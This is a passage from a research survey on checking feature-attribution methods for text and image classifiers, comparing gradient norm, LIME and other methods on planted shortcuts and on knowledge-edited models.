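| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

No method is reliable across both models. The gradient norm is nearly perfect on BERT but finds only about half of the paired tokens on the LSTM. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. On BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length lowered precision on these reviews from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.45. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little.

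These figures measure the quality of attributions. To check a test, a researcher would run it on the same model and inputs and see whether it gives higher scores to the attributions with high precision. On BERT, a good test should score the gradient norm well above gradient times input. On the LSTM's ordered pairs it should do the opposite, so a test that always scores the same method higher would fail.

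The gradient norm did well on Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's fine-tuned model, as it did in the BERT column. But KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME, did no better than random in their test, whereas LIME usually found BERT's planted tokens. The models, data and settings all differ, so this comparison can't show whether their test is wrong. They chose datasets without marked answers because they didn't want human intuition to influence the evaluation. That objection doesn't apply to planted shortcuts, where the model's own behaviour is the evidence for the answer.

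The most useful inputs for such a check would be texts where the shortcut contradicts the rest of the text. Bastings and colleagues ran a version of their experiment on such texts and got similar precision. Suppose a negative review contains the planted token for "positive", and the model classifies it as positive. Rewriting that token should change the prediction to negative, so an attribution that ranks the token first should succeed with one edit. In a positive review with the same token, the remaining words would still support "positive" after the rewrite, so a correct attribution would need a much larger edit.

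The check could also expose an editor that adds evidence. If the editor has learned the planted tokens, it may write the opposite token into any blank it fills. Predictions would then flip for almost any attribution, even one that ranks punctuation as most important.

Some researchers have tested attributions on data with partly known answers. Eckstein and colleagues' artificial images had known class rules, and Yin and colleagues' parser experiment relied on a noun that the model had to use. The backdoors planted by He and colleagues served as a separate test, not as a check on flip tests. GRAIL's Mixed dataset contains three added features that its designers labelled as a shortcut, an informative feature and a distractor. GRAIL gave them average scores of 0.501, 0.390 and 0.063, which is the intended order. With signs ignored, however, the distractor's average was 0.253, half the shortcut's,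 so its positive and negative scores on single inputs had partly cancelled out in the signed average.

A test that succeeds on planted shortcuts can recognise correct attributions when the evidence is conspicuous, but it might still fail when the evidence is spread over many ordinary words.

### Models with edited knowledge

Another way to get a known answer is to change a model's reasons while keeping its output the same. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this for written explanations. One of its questions is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, the grape and the kiwifruit. If the model is edited to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture, the answer is still two, but the fruits are now the countertop and the kiwifruit. An explanation that cites the grape as a fruit is faithful to the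 original model but not to the edited one.

For each such pair of explanations, a good faithfulness metric should give the faithful one a better score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs where this happens the metric's diagnosticity. They tested seven metrics on four tasks and two language models, with a benchmark of 0.50. No metric beat the benchmark in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable one, which paraphrases the explanation, was significantly better in five. Another, which replaces the explanation with filler, scored 0.824 for one model and 0.280 for the other on the same fact-checking task.

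The metric based on counterfactual edits scored 0.000 in all eight cases, which is worse than guessing, probably because of ties. The metric gives a yes-or-no result, and if both explanations in a pair get the same result, the faithful one doesn't win. Zaman and Srivastava found that continuous versions of other metrics did consistently better than yes-or-no versions. Flip tests of attributions have a similar problem when most predictions flip for every attribution or for none, as happened with news articles in the editor test.

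This method also depends on whether the edit worked. Zaman and Srivastava expected an edited model to assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This happened less than half the time on their analogy task, so the answers treated as correct there may be wrong. The metrics' rankings were still similar under two editing techniques, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96.

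Their study doesn't cover feature attributions, but the idea would carry over. A researcher could take two models that give the same prediction for different reasons, compute an attribution from each, and test both attributions on one of the models. The attribution from the other model should score worse. Realistic edits would make this hard when two features are nearly equal, because a model that uses one and a model that uses the other behave alike on almost every realistic input.

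### Random attributions and several generators

The easiest check is to compare attributions with a random ranking, and researchers have applied it to several counterfactual tests. It shows whether a test distinguishes any attribution from noise. The editor test did so on film reviews but barely did on news articles.

An attribution scoring above random doesn't show that the test measures how well attributions explain the classifier. In Eckstein and colleagues' image test, ranking pixels by how much the generator had changed them beat random choice on every dataset, though this ranking ignores the classifier. It is a more informative baseline than random choice, because if an attribution can't beat a ranking that uses only the generator, its score gives no evidence about the model.

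Repeating a test with several generators shows whether the result depends on one tool. The three text editors gave mostly consistent results, but the two replacements in GRAIL's evaluation, which were much less alike, gave sharply different ones. Consistent results from dissimilar generators are therefore stronger evidence than consistent results from similar ones, although dissimilar generators can still share a bias.

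Song and colleagues' experiment with blurred maps exposed a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. The same check for bias would suit counterfactual tests on images, where hybrids with visible seams and generators that handle scattered patches badly may both favour compact maps.
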